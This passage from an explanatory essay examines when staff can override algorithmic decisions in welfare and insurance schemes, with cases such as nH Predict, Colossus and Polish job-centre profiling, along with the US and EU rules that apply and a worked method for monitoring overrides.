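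The department adopted an emergency rule, and Griffen held it in contempt for doing so. The state's Supreme Court reversed the contempt finding in 2019, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019). By then the state was moving to a different tool. Three more recipients sued because the state had stopped or cut their care under the new tool while their appeals were pending. A federal appeals court let the suit proceed without deciding who was right, according to Midpage's *Ginger Elder v. Cindy Gillespie* (2022). The state settled in 2023 for $460,000, as Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023) reports.

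None of these rulings required the state to restore its nurses' discretion. A state that announces an algorithm clearly, explains its notices and keeps paying during appeals could satisfy all of them and still forbid every override.

### nH Predict and the predicted discharge date

UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, private health insurance that older Americans can choose instead of the government's Medicare coverage. Many members need a few weeks in a nursing home after a hospital stay, and UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses a program called nH Predict to estimate how long they will need to stay. A case manager enters details such as the patient's age, living situation and physical abilities, and the program compares the patient with similar ones in a database of 6 million, according to a description quoted in the American Council on Science and Health's *The AIgorithm That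 Said No*. The program produces an expected length of stay and a discharge date.

Formally, a patient's coverage does not depend on this estimate. Care coordinators follow her progress and make recommendations, and medical directors, who are physicians, review refusals. A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth division that includes naviHealth, told Becker's that the tool is only a guide and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

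The health news site STAT reported in November 2023 that managers had told naviHealth staff to keep nursing-home stays within 1% of the predicted length, and that staff who departed from the prediction risked discipline. UnitedHealth disputes that the prediction tool determines coverage, and no court has ruled on these reports.

A target of 1% would leave very little room for local knowledge. On a predicted stay of 20 days, that is less than five hours. If the target applied to the average across a coordinator's patients, she could pool the margins. Five predicted stays of 20 days would give her one spare day in total, so to give one patient two extra days she would have to cut a day from the other four patients' stays. Ten such stays would cover both days but leave nothing for anyone else. Once she had used up the margin, she would have a reason to look for patients to discharge early, even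 if none were ready to leave.

The families of several patients are suing UnitedHealth in Minnesota on behalf of its members, alleging that it used nH Predict in place of physicians to refuse care. The judge dismissed several of their claims because federal Medicare law takes precedence over state law. He let them pursue breach of contract, since the plan documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

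In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over records, going back to November 2017, of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on this kind of care. These records could confirm or refute reports that staff were pressured. The order did not require the company to disclose the program's source code, which would show how the program arrives at 20 days but not whether a coordinator felt free to ask for 25.

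The court also cited a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's refusals of care after hospital stays more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This fits the families' account, but naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures, any of which could have raised refusals. UnitedHealth says naviHealth does not use the program for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute-care hospitals. If refusals rose just as fast there, the program would be a less likely cause. The court excluded documents about policies at those facilities, which makes sense in a contract dispute but removes a useful comparison.

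The lawsuit's best-known allegation is that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, but that figure is the share of appeals that patients won. The families also allege that only about 0.2% of members appeal. If both figures are right, 10,000 refusals lead to 20 appeals, of which 18 succeed. Nobody has examined the other 9,980 refusals, so the share of all refusals that were wrong could be anything from 0.2% to nearly 100%.

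The share of appeals that succeed depends partly on what the person hearing them feels able to change. A doctor or judge who reassesses a patient's needs will overturn far more refusals than an official who believes the formula can't be questioned. Arkansas recipients won fewer than 5% of their appeals, but that doesn't show that the Arkansas algorithm is more accurate than nH Predict.

The families have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them represent all affected members, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026). In August 2026 the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence based on the prices that regulators had approved. The dispute concerns the families' unusual measure of damages. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum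 of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) argues that members overpaid because they bought a plan with human review and did not get it. On this theory, a member could be owed money even if every refusal was medically correct.

Delay matters here in a way it may not for a damaged roof, because a patient can die before an appeal is decided. Ross and Herman, reporting on Medicare Advantage for STAT, quote the chief operating officer of a New York hospice whose patients were expected to die within three months, while appeals lasted up to two and a half years. An appeal that succeeds after the patient's death can recover the family's money but cannot provide the weeks of care the patient missed.

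### Polish clerks who could change a profile

Poland's job centres began profiling unemployed people in 2014. Software scored each person's answers to 24 questions and assigned one of three profiles, which determined what help the centre could offer. People in the third profile, rated furthest from finding work, had access to few of the ordinary training and job schemes. The clerk who asked the questions could change the profile.

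Clerks changed the profile in 0.58% of cases, according to ministry figures published by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group. The bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study overrode algorithmic recommendations about 30 times as often. Nobody established that the profiles were accurate enough to justify so few changes. If 10% were wrong, the clerks corrected fewer than 6% of the errors, even if every change was an improvement.

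Panoptykon attributed the low rate of overrides to lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors, and a belief that the computer was objective. Only the last is automation bias, since the other two could stop a clerk from overriding a profile even if the clerk knew it was wrong.

The official rate counts only open disagreement, so it would also miss clerks who got the profile they wanted by adjusting the answers they entered.

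Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that parliament, not a minister, had to specify in a statute which data the system could use. The government dropped profiling the following year. As in Arkansas, the judges objected to how officials had made the rules and did not decide how much power a clerk should have.

### Colossus and the price of an injury

Allstate, a large American insurer, began using a program called Colossus in the mid-1990s to help value injuries from car accidents. Colossus estimates a payment for pain and suffering, which is harder to value than lost wages or medical bills. The Idaho Department of Insurance's *Consent Order* (2010), which reproduces an agreement between Allstate and state regulators, describes how the program works.

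1. The adjuster enters detailed medical information, which the program matches to some 600 injury profiles.
2. About 10,000 rules convert this information into points for the severity of the injury.
3. A curve converts the points into a range of dollar amounts.
4. The adjuster enters any bills, lost wages and share of blame, and the program adds or subtracts them.

The adjuster did not have to pay the resulting amount. An experienced colleague, whom Allstate called an evaluation consultant, discussed the claim with the adjuster and set a negotiating range. Adjusters could also consider matters the program did not assess, such as whether a witness was believable.

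Allstate settled more than 90% of these claims within the consultant's range. That range was a human judgement and might have been well above or below the one Colossus produced, so the percentage does not show that staff followed the program. The regulators found no evidence that Allstate required settlements near the Colossus figure, and they did not report how often staff departed from it.

Their examination, which began in 2009, covered more than a million pages of documents and data on nearly 2 million claims. The examiners found no institutional problem of underpayment, but they did not open individual claim files, so they could not tell whether the program had undervalued a particular injury or whether an adjuster had noticed.

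Allstate agreed to pay $10 million under an agreement that 45 states joined (Claims Journal, 2010). The money went to regulators, not claimants, mainly to train examiners to monitor such software. Allstate also agreed to tell claimants that it might use Colossus, to audit its use of the program, and not to reward staff for settling above or below the program's valuation. It admitted no wrongdoing. The agreement ran until the end of 2015.

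The regulators' main concern was *tuning*. Every 12 to 18 months, Allstate updated the curve with recent settlements, separately for each of 119 regions. An adjuster who did not follow the program could therefore affect later claims as well as her own.

Suppose Colossus values an injury at $10,000, but $12,000 would be right. Each year a share *q* of adjusters notice and pay $12,000, the rest pay what the program recommends, and Allstate resets the value to the average settlement. After *n* updates the program is still too low by

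$2,000 × (1 − q)ⁿ

The shortfall after ten updates is about $700 if 10% of adjusters depart from the program, and still more than $1,600 if only 2% do. If none do, the program keeps learning from its own answers and never improves. The same happens if whoever tunes the program leaves the higher settlements out of the sample.

CLM, a trade publication for claims professionals, reports that regional managers had too much discretion over tuning and that settlements were inconsistent between regions. Retuning the program changes its recommendation for every similar injury in the region, whereas an adjuster who departs from it changes only one payment. The examiners found no improper tuning in any particular case, but they wanted uniform rules for choosing the sample. The Consumer Federation of America (2012) was still worried that insurers could manipulate such systems against claimants.

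### Crop insurance without an assessor

Index insurance uses no assessor. A farmer's policy pays if, for example, rainfall at a weather station drops below a set amount or a satellite image shows unusually sparse vegetation in the area. The insurer saves the cost of visiting thousands of small farms, and the farmer can't increase the payment by neglecting her crop, because the payment doesn't depend on it.

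The weakness is *basis risk*, the chance that the index doesn't match what happens in the field. It may rain at the station but not on a farm ten miles away, or pests may eat a well-watered crop. The farmer then loses her harvest and receives nothing, and because she has paid the premium, she is worse off than if she had not bought insurance. *Weather Based Crop Insurance in India* (Clarke, Mahul and colleagues, 2012) estimated that a farmer who lost her entire crop had about a one-in-three chance of getting no payment.

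The rainfall reading is correct, so changing it would be dishonest. Some schemes instead add a ground check. They pay automatically if the index crosses the threshold. If it does not, farmers can ask for an inspection, in which someone cuts and weighs a sample of the crop. Flatnes and Carter proposed such a scheme for rice growers in Tanzania. India's national crop insurance bases most payments on the average yield of an area, but it also sends assessors to individual farms after local disasters such as hail, if the farmer reports the damage within 72 hours.

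An insurer that offers free inspections may get a request from everybody who was not paid. One way to limit requests is a deposit, which the farmer loses if the inspection finds no serious loss. If the payment is *P*, the deposit is *d* and the farmer's chance of success is *p*, she gains on average by asking only when

p × P > (1 − p) × d

which is the same as p > d / (P + d). With a payment of $100 and a deposit of $10, she should ask if she thinks she has more than a 9% chance. The deposit therefore puts off farmers who know that their crop is fine. But a farmer who has just lost her harvest may not have $10, so an insurer might do better to let a village pay one deposit together.

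Measuring the village's average yield instead of a single field's also keeps most of the original advantage, because one farmer's neglect barely changes the average. But a farmer whose field alone has failed still gets nothing.

The inspector in such a scheme has much less discretion than an Arkansas nurse had before 2016. She weighs the crop and applies a threshold the insurer set in advance. This works because a harvest, unlike Mrs Adler's confusion, can be measured by weight.

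### Why staff leave a result alone

| Scheme | Formal power to depart from the result | Pressure against doing so | How often staff did so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas, from 2016 | None for nurses | A ban | No lawful way to do so |
| nH Predict | Physicians decide, coordinators recommend | Reported target and discipline | Unknown |
| Polish profiling | Clerk may change the profile | Lack of time, fear of supervisors | 0.58% |
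| Colossus | Adjuster and consultant set the range | Second person involved in each valuation | Unknown |
| Index insurance | None, unless there is a ground check | Cost of a visit | Depends on the scheme |

Formal authority alone would not predict how these schemes worked. Polish clerks had more power than Australia's assessors, yet they left 99.4% of profiles unchanged. If STAT's reports are accurate, a coordinator at naviHealth could recommend a longer stay, but doing so might count against her at her next evaluation. McLaughlin and Spiess's theory describes her position well, because she risks a personal penalty only when she departs from the prediction.

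Requiring a reason does not always have this effect. Allegheny County's hotline workers often dropped "mandatory" investigations although they needed a supervisor's approval, and Kentucky's judges often overrode recommendations although they had to give a reason. The effect seems to depend on whether the organisation treats a departure as an ordinary part of the job or as something the assessor must answer for. These comparisons are loose, since a judge and a job-centre clerk differ in many other ways, including how easily they can lose their jobs.

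Targets and workload can also do harm together. A coordinator with a few patients might have time to document why one of them needs another week, but with many more she would have to choose which patients to argue for, and might choose those whose families complain.

Case reports are good evidence that these pressures exist but poor evidence of how common they are. Lawyers and journalists look for people who have lost care, so the record includes Tammy Dobbs but nobody who gained hours because the algorithm corrected a mean-spirited nurse's assessment. Arkansas says many people received more hours, and some of them may have been such cases. The reports also cannot establish what would have happened if staff had been free to override the algorithm. Arkansas's nurses might have restored Ethel Jacobs's 11 hours, but they might also have given extra hours to people they liked, as the state feared.

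### American rules on who may refuse a claim

American lawmakers have responded mainly by regulating refusals of health insurance claims. Insurers can usually still let software approve a claim by itself. This focuses doctors' time on refusals, which fits the argument that a wrongful refusal does more harm than an overpayment.

The federal agency that runs Medicare tightened its rules for Medicare Advantage from January 2024. When an insurer decides whether care is medically necessary, it must consider the patient's medical history, her doctors' recommendations and her clinical notes. In guidance the following month, the agency applied this to predictions like nH Predict's. An insurer may use an algorithm to help estimate how long a patient will need nursing-home care, but it cannot end her coverage just because the predicted date has arrived. It must reassess her condition first. A physician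 or another professional with suitable expertise must also review any refusal on medical grounds before the insurer issues it.

Several states have passed laws of their own.

| Law | What it requires | Would a signature alone be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1120 (in force 2025) | A licensed, competent professional decides on any refusal, delay or change on medical grounds, after considering the patient's history and circumstances | No |
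| Texas, SB 815 (in force 2025) | Reviewers may not use an automated system to make a refusal, wholly or partly | No |
| Nebraska, LB 77 (in force 2026) | An algorithm may not be the sole basis for a refusal on medical grounds | Arguably, if the signer took even a brief look |
| Arizona, HB 2175 (in force July 2026) | A medical director reviews each refusal on medical grounds and uses independent judgement | No |

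If a law bans refusals based *solely* on an algorithm, an insurer can argue that a physician who glanced at the file supplied a second basis. California and Arizona set out what the reviewer has to do, which makes that argument harder. Texas's law is the strictest as written, but its ban on even partial use could lead to disputes about whether an algorithm gave administrative help or contributed to the decision.

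A physician's signature does not show how long the physician spent on a claim, so it cannot prove that a review took place. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. All of these refusals could have been lawful under a rule that required only a human signature. Cigna disputed ProPublica's account and said that the process sped up payment for routine tests.

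These laws also have limited reach. State insurance laws generally do not bind large employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves. In Medicare Advantage, federal law can displace state law, as it did when the Minnesota judge dismissed several claims against UnitedHealth. The four state laws cover only health care, so they would not protect someone whose car-accident claim went through Colossus.

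A qualified physician who reads the whole file can still be under pressure to agree with the software. The 2010 Allstate agreement addressed this pressure by barring rewards for settling above or below the program's value. A similar ban for nursing-home stays would have to cover the coordinators as well as the physicians who sign, because the coordinators follow the patient's progress and recommend whether she stays.

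## How to design the review

### The legal minimum in Europe

An organisation in the European Union that automates claims has to give claimants some access to a human, whatever its policy on overrides. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to face decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the claimant ask a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the result. A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards, but Article 22 doesn't specify them, so a benefit claimant's exact rights depend heavily on national law.

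Green points out that the word "solely" lets an organisation avoid the rule with a nominal signature, the same weakness as in Nebraska's insurance law. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A lender had turned down an applicant with a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Polish job centres, where clerks hardly ever changed a profile, might have had trouble under this ruling. But the ruling doesn't settle how much a human must do before a decision stops being automated.

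The wording of Article 22 may also change. The European Commission proposed a package of changes to digital law on 19 November 2025, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The digital-rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the package would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. By March 2026, a draft compromise among the member states appeared to have dropped that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

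The EU's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation (European Commission, *Article 14*). Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Australia's home-care software shows why both requirements matter, because it had an override function that assessors had no authority to use.

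The high-risk list covers AI that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits and services. It also covers AI that prices life and health insurance, but not AI that handles car or house claims. Software that only applies rules written by humans generally falls outside the Act. Mrs Adler's points table is software of that kind, so Article 14 would probably not help her.

The EU has postponed these duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies them to benefit systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

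### Green's objection

Green thinks duties like these can do more harm than good. He examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 rely on human discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it. He argues that most research shows people are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong, so the promised protection is largely imaginary. He also argues that promising this protection makes it easier to adopt a bad system.

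Relying on assessors to override errors also shifts the blame onto them. After police in Detroit arrested the wrong man because of a false facial-recognition match, the companies that had produced the system and the police chief blamed the officers' investigation, although the officers had not chosen the software. A claims agency could similarly defend a faulty points table by saying that the nurse assessing the claim should have overridden it.

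Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that the planned form of human oversight works, and to get public approval. If the algorithm leaves out something essential, the agency should add it or stop using the algorithm. This is a strong argument against leaving assessors to deal with a fault the agency knows about, but a weaker one against overrides for rare facts, because no form could have a question about everything that might happen to a family.

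The best reply to Green is to accept his demand for evidence and turn the duty into something an agency can test. Before launch, the agency could commit to targets, such as assessors catching at least 30% of wrong results and at least 60% of their overrides improving the result. It would then measure both figures and change the software or the review if they fell short.

As a cheap preliminary test, the agency could give assessors 50 deliberately wrong results in a training exercise and count how many they question. The fault in Allegheny County created a similar test by accident. The exercise would measure how well assessors notice odd results, but not how well they discover relevant facts about a claimant, such as that a daughter is moving abroad.

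Records matter for the same reason. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a Commission discussion forum, argues that an organisation should be able to reconstruct whether a person could really have intervened in a given case. A log that contains only the word "approved" would not make that possible. The post is one contributor's view, not official guidance.

Green also notes that some official guidance treats decisions as automated if the human agrees with the software too often. An agency might respond by setting a minimum override rate. This would be a mistake because, as the software improves, assessors would have to overturn a growing number of correct results to reach it.

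### What counts as a reason

An agency can allow overrides under an open clause, such as the "best interests" ground that the Australian Ombudsman recommended. Alternatively, it can limit them to a closed list of circumstances, such as a carer's departure or a price rise after a declared storm.

A closed list of grounds for override makes assessors more consistent and their overrides easier to audit. But it fails when something happens that nobody foresaw, which is when an override is most useful. And if the agency can describe a circumstance precisely enough to list, it can usually add that circumstance to the form instead. An open clause covers unforeseen circumstances, but it also allows assessors to override out of sympathy, haste or a personal view of how generous the scheme should be.

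A compromise is to leave the subject open but restrict the kind of reason. The assessor may rely on anything relevant, provided she names a checkable fact that the system lacked and explains how it changes the result. Whoever reviews the override can then ask:

- Is the fact true?
- Did the system already have it, directly or through another answer?
- Would it change the right result for any claimant in the same position?

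The daughter's move passes all three tests. "Mrs Adler struggles with stairs" fails the second because she already has 3 points for stairs on the form. Assessors and reviewers need a list of the system's inputs to apply the second test. Such a list also reduced errors in the experiment by Balakrishnan and colleagues.

Under the rule, the nurse can't change the award based on her impression that Mrs Adler is more confused than she seems, but the agency could let that impression trigger a memory test or a second visit. If the test confirms the nurse's suspicion, she can record the result as a fact. If it doesn't, Mrs Adler has lost an hour but keeps all her care.

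An override should also have a start date and a review date. The nurse could propose 6 hours until the daughter leaves and 11 afterwards. If the daughter changes her mind, the agency can cancel the increase before it takes effect.

There is some reason to relax the rule for unusual claims. Chen and colleagues describe a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha in which merchants could change the advice of a central planning system. Their changes lowered profits overall but raised them for newer, growing products with little sales history. By analogy, an insurer could accept weaker evidence for an override if the roof is made of a material its software has rarely priced. It should check the invoices afterwards, because a finding about retail products may not apply to roofs.

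### Which way an override may go

Allowing assessors only to raise awards protects claimants from harsh assessors but does not protect the budget from generous ones. If nurses raise 40 weekly awards by 5 hours each, they use 200 more hours a week, enough for about 33 new awards of 6 hours. An agency that also lets nurses lower awards could recover some of those hours, for instance from people whose relatives have moved in.

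British councils have used a rule that protects public money by allowing overrides in only one direction. In 2011, the Department for Work and Pensions issued guidance allowing councils to adopt *risk-based verification* for housing benefit, which helps tenants on low incomes pay their rent. Software rates each claim as low, medium or high risk, and the rating determines how much evidence the claimant must provide. Staff may move a claim to a higher risk category in exceptional cases, but not to a lower one.

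In risk-based verification, a rule that lets officers raise a claim's risk rating but not lower it stops them from approving a friend's claim without the extra checks. It also protects them from claimants who press them to skip those checks. But an officer who knows that a high-risk claim is genuine still has to demand the extra documents, and the claimant may fall behind with her rent while she looks for them. The label "upward-only" doesn't show whether a rule benefits claimants, since an upward override brings them more help in home care but more checks in risk-based verification. An agency should therefore describe a one-way rule by who gains from it.

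The ratings can also appear more accurate than they are. Suppose a council finds errors in 10% of high-risk claims and 2% of low-risk ones. Part of the gap may exist only because staff examined the high-risk claims more closely. To find out, the council would have to run the full set of checks on a random sample of low-risk claims.

Research on company sales forecasts provides some evidence about how the size and direction of an override affect accuracy. Fildes and colleagues, whose 2009 study Chen and colleagues cite, compared statistical forecasts with the versions that staff had adjusted. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often reduced it. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones, apparently because staff were too optimistic. Sympathy might affect nurses in a similar way, but that would need checking. The finding about size is easier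 to apply, because an insurer could refuse overrides that change a price by less than 10%, since differences that small are often noise.

A one-way override can set a minimum instead of a fixed amount, much as the petrol-station manager in Chen and colleagues' example sets a maximum. In a storm week, an adjuster could set a minimum of $16,000 for a roof the software prices at $10,000. If the insurer updates its price list before paying and the software then prices the roof at $17,000, the owner gets $17,000.

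### Who approves it

| Who decides | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor alone | Quick, and she has seen the claimant | Nobody checks her reason before the result changes |
| Assessor with a supervisor's approval | A second person checks the fact | The supervisor may discourage overrides to save money or trouble |
| Separate panel | Less dependent on one person's opinion | Slow, and the panel has usually not met the claimant |

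If a supervisor needs 15 minutes to check a fact and assessors propose 200 overrides a year, approvals take 50 hours of supervisors' time, which is little for an agency with thousands of claims. The assessor's time may matter more. A form that takes her 40 minutes at the end of a day of visits will discourage good overrides along with bad ones. Saxena and colleagues concluded from their time in a child-welfare agency that algorithms can support professional discretion, but only if the surrounding procedures support it too. For a nurse, those procedures would include time in her schedule to write down her findings.

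The supervisor should confirm the fact and its effect, not recalculate the award. If the supervisor has not answered within five working days, the override could take effect provisionally, so that the claimant does not suffer because of an office delay.

The agency could also vary an assessor's authority by the size of the change and the type of reason for it. An adjuster might be allowed to raise a roof price by up to 60% on her own if she attaches two roofers' quotes, but need approval for anything more. A panel is best kept for cases that are still in doubt after a further test or visit. The EU's AI Act requires at least two people to verify a result only for some systems that identify people by their physical features, so agencies have no general European model for review by more than one person.

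### A working model from child welfare

Many American child-welfare agencies use Structured Decision Making, a set of tools that combines several of these choices. One tool scores a family on facts such as earlier reports of abuse and places it in one of four risk levels, from low to very high. Details vary between states, but California's version has been typical.

A *policy override* moves a family to the highest risk level, whatever its score, when the worker finds one of a few listed circumstances, such as a severe non-accidental injury to a child. The worker decides only whether the circumstance exists, because the agency has set the resulting risk level in advance.

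A *discretionary override* lets the worker change the level for a reason that is not on the list. She has to explain the reason, get a supervisor's approval, and limit the change to one level. At the initial assessment she can only raise the level, but when she reassesses the family some months later, she can also lower it.

The change of direction makes sense because a worker who barely knows a family may be wrong to reassure herself, but after months of visits she has better grounds for lowering its risk level. A home-care agency could adopt a similar sequence, allowing only increases at the first visit and permitting decreases once the nurse has seen how the claimant manages with the help.

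The one-level limit caps the harm a single bad override can do. In Mrs Adler's scheme, it would still allow the move from 6 hours to 11, because those are neighbouring bands. It would not allow a move from 3 hours to 11, however good the reason, so the agency would need a way to send cases to a panel on the rare occasions when they call for a bigger change.

Software could apply a policy override itself if the form had a question about each listed circumstance, and every worker would get the same result, so it is hardly an override in the sense used for Mrs Adler's nurse. The discretionary override is the one that tests local knowledge. Requirements for written justification and a supervisor's approval are common, but Green lists them among the practices that researchers still need to evaluate. Structured Decision Making is therefore a model for organising overrides, but it does not prove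 that they improve decisions.

### Rationing overrides

An agency could also limit the number of overrides. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) works out how a caseworker should use a limited allowance. In its model, two households compete for one place in each period, and the standing policy gives it to the household that is worse off. If the other household would benefit more, the caseworker can override the policy and gain the difference between the two benefits, but she can do this only *K* times in *T* periods.

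The assessor does best to override only if she gains at least as much today as she can expect to gain by saving the override for later.

Suppose Mrs Adler's nurse has one override left and two visits to make. On half of all visits an override would gain nothing, on a quarter it would gain 2 useful hours of care, and on a quarter it would gain 10. If she saves the override for the last visit, she can expect to gain

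¼ × 2 + ¼ × 10 = 3 hours

At the current visit, she should therefore use it for a gain of 10 hours but not for a gain of 2. If she had three visits left, the threshold would be

¼ × 10 + ¾ × 3 = 4.75 hours

because she would have two more chances of finding a 10-hour case. The threshold falls as the end of the period approaches, and it rises as her allowance runs out.

Pokharel and colleagues prove that the scale of the gains does not affect how often she should override. If every gain doubled, to 4 and 20 hours, the value of waiting would double too, and she would make the same choices. Their relative sizes do matter. If most gains are modest but a few are enormous, she should wait for an enormous one. If they are all similar, she should use her overrides early. The proof assumes that the gains are independent from one period to the next and that she knows their distribution, which no nurse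 does in practice.

The model fits housing, where somebody has to go without if there is only one place, but it fits an entitlement less well. The claimant who would have gained 2 hours gets the wrong award because her nurse is saving the override for someone else. An agency that owes each person individual consideration would find this hard to defend.

Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records of homeless households in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers placed each household in an emergency shelter or in transitional housing, which was scarcer. The caseworkers had no algorithm to override, so the researchers trained a small decision tree on 34 facts about each household to predict the usual placement. They counted any placement that differed from the prediction as an override.

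Caseworkers' choices varied with the number of vacancies. The odds that a caseworker would send a household to a shelter against the prediction were 19% lower when about four more households than usual had left transitional housing in the previous week. The odds of an override in either direction were 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday. The researchers acknowledge that this may be because difficult cases pile up over the weekend.

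These findings could mean that caseworkers were rationing their discretion, or that they were filling empty beds. Some of the overrides may be mistakes by the decision tree, and nobody measured whether the households gained from them. The study therefore doesn't test whether a cap improves decisions. But it suggests that two similar households could get different placements because one arrived in a week with more vacancies.

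If an agency wants to cap overrides anyway, it should set the cap for a whole team. Suppose 5% of claimants have a good reason for an override, and each nurse makes 100 visits and may override 5 results. By chance, some nurses will see 8 deserving claimants and others 2. On average, about 17% of deserving claimants would be denied an override because their nurse had already used all 5. If 20 nurses shared an allowance of 100, only about 4% would be denied one because the team had used its allowance.

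A softer limit would do less damage. When a team passes the expected number of overrides, its manager could examine the reasons for the latest ones without blocking any. A sudden rise could equally be due to a generous new nurse or to software that has stopped working properly.

### How to monitor overrides

Monitoring has to show whether overrides improve results and what assessors have missed. The agency can do this in six steps.

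1. *Ask before showing the result.* The assessor notes anything important that the form has left out. Green cites experiments in which people used algorithms better after making a preliminary judgement of their own. The notes also provide material for the test of whether assessors know anything the system doesn't. She must still be able to add a reason later, since people often mention important things at the door.
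2. *Record the override.* The file keeps the original answers, the system's result, the new result, the reason and the approver's decision.
3. *Give each reason a code.* A few codes are enough, such as "fact not on the form", "known future change", "local price or lack of a provider" and "other". The assessor adds a sentence in her own words, because codes alone can hide differences between cases.
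4. *Reassess a random sample.* A second assessor visits soon after the first, without knowing the system's result or whether anyone changed it. The sample must include results that nobody overrode.
5. *Calculate the override rate and precision* for each assessor, office and group of claimants.
6. *Return repeated reasons* to the people who control the form and the rules, with a date by which they must reply.

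Suppose assessors override 200 of 10,000 results, and the agency has second assessors visit 100 of the claimants with overrides and 400 of the others.

| | Overridden | Left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Results | 200 | 9,800 |
| Claimants in the sample | 100 | 400 |
| Finding | 65 overrides improved the result | 20 results were wrong |
| Estimate for everyone | 130 improved, 70 made worse | 490 wrong results missed |

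The override precision is 65%, and overrides have reduced the number of errors by 60. But assessors have found only 130 of about 620 wrong results, or 21%. The agency would have missed this if it had sampled only the overrides. It should give assessors more time or better training in what to look for, rather than restricting overrides.

The estimate of 490 is rough because it comes from a sample of 400, and the true number could easily lie between 280 and 700. A second assessor can also be wrong, as noise audits show, so a third person should examine the cases where the second assessment differs from the result. If that person confirms only 10 of the 20 apparent errors, the estimate falls to 245.

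Figures for individual assessors need even more caution. If 5 of a nurse's 8 overrides were improvements, her true precision could be anything from about 25% to 90%, so a ranking of nurses based on such figures would mostly reflect luck. The agency should combine several years of data, or begin with figures for offices and teams. It should also tell each assessor what the second assessments found, because she may have no other way to learn whether her overrides were right.

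Groups of claimants can have equal override rates and still be treated unequally. If assessors override 2% of results for both people with dementia and everyone else, but 10% of the remaining results are wrong for people with dementia and 4% for everyone else, people with dementia are getting worse decisions. Comparing offices also matters, because differences between offices can become differences between groups, as they apparently did in Kentucky.

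The agency should decide in advance how it will respond to a poor precision figure. If precision falls below the break-even point, which depends on how much harm each kind of error does, the natural response would be to require approval for overrides or to stop accepting one type of reason for them. A complete ban would also block overrides made for reasons that work.

### Turning a repeated reason into a question

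Suppose that in 40 of the 200 overrides, the nurse's reason was that a family carer would stop helping within three months, which the form doesn't ask about. The agency phones the families and confirms that 36 of the carers did stop. This is common enough to include in the form, so the agency adds a question: "Does the carer expect to stop within the next three months, and if so, when?" If the answer is yes, the software stops applying the 5-point deduction from that date.

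The question mainly helps people whose nurses never heard about the change. If 4 of the 400 claimants in the sample without overrides had a departing carer, there were probably about 98 such people among the 9,800, though 4 cases are too few for a precise figure. Including the 36, about 134 people would get the right result from the form. If the question takes 30 seconds, asking all 10,000 claimants would take about 83 hours, or 37 minutes for each person it helps.

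It will also make the assessors look worse. They now make 160 overrides, of which 94 are improvements, so their precision falls from 65% to 59%. This happens because the form now handles some of the easiest cases correctly, leaving the harder ones to the assessors, and not because any nurse has become less skilled. An agency that punished staff for the lower precision would be punishing them for improving the form.

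The agency should test the question before relying on it. Some people may not know when a carer will leave, and others will learn that "yes" brings more hours. Asking for a date and a phone number would discourage false answers without requiring every family to produce a plane ticket. The agency should also write to current claimants who have a family carer, because it cannot use its records to identify the 98 people it has already missed.

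If the assessors had argued in the 40 overrides that a 5-point deduction is too large when the daughter works full-time, the agency would need to change the points rather than add a question. In Australia this might require new regulations. Until the points changed, the assessors could keep overriding for that reason, and the monitoring figures would show how often they did. This partly answers Green's objection, because the people in charge of the rules would have to refuse in writing to fix a known fault before leaving it to the nurses.

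### A sample override form

Here the nurse visits Mrs Adler on 1 February, and the daughter leaves on 15 March.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What did you note before seeing the result? | Nothing. The daughter told me as I was leaving. |
| What was the system's result? | 7 points, 6 hours |
| Are all the recorded answers correct? If not, correct them and stop here. | Yes |
| What fact did the system lack? | The daughter, who is the only family carer, moves abroad on 15 March. |
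| How can someone else check it? | Phone the daughter or ask to see her booking. |
| Could another answer already reflect it? | No. The form asks only about care now. |
| Which reason code applies? | Known future change |
| How does it change the calculation? | It removes the 5-point deduction, which makes 12 points. |
| What result do you propose, and from when? | 11 hours from 15 March |
| When should someone check again? | 15 June |
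| Supervisor's decision, due by 8 February | Approved on 4 February after a call to the daughter |

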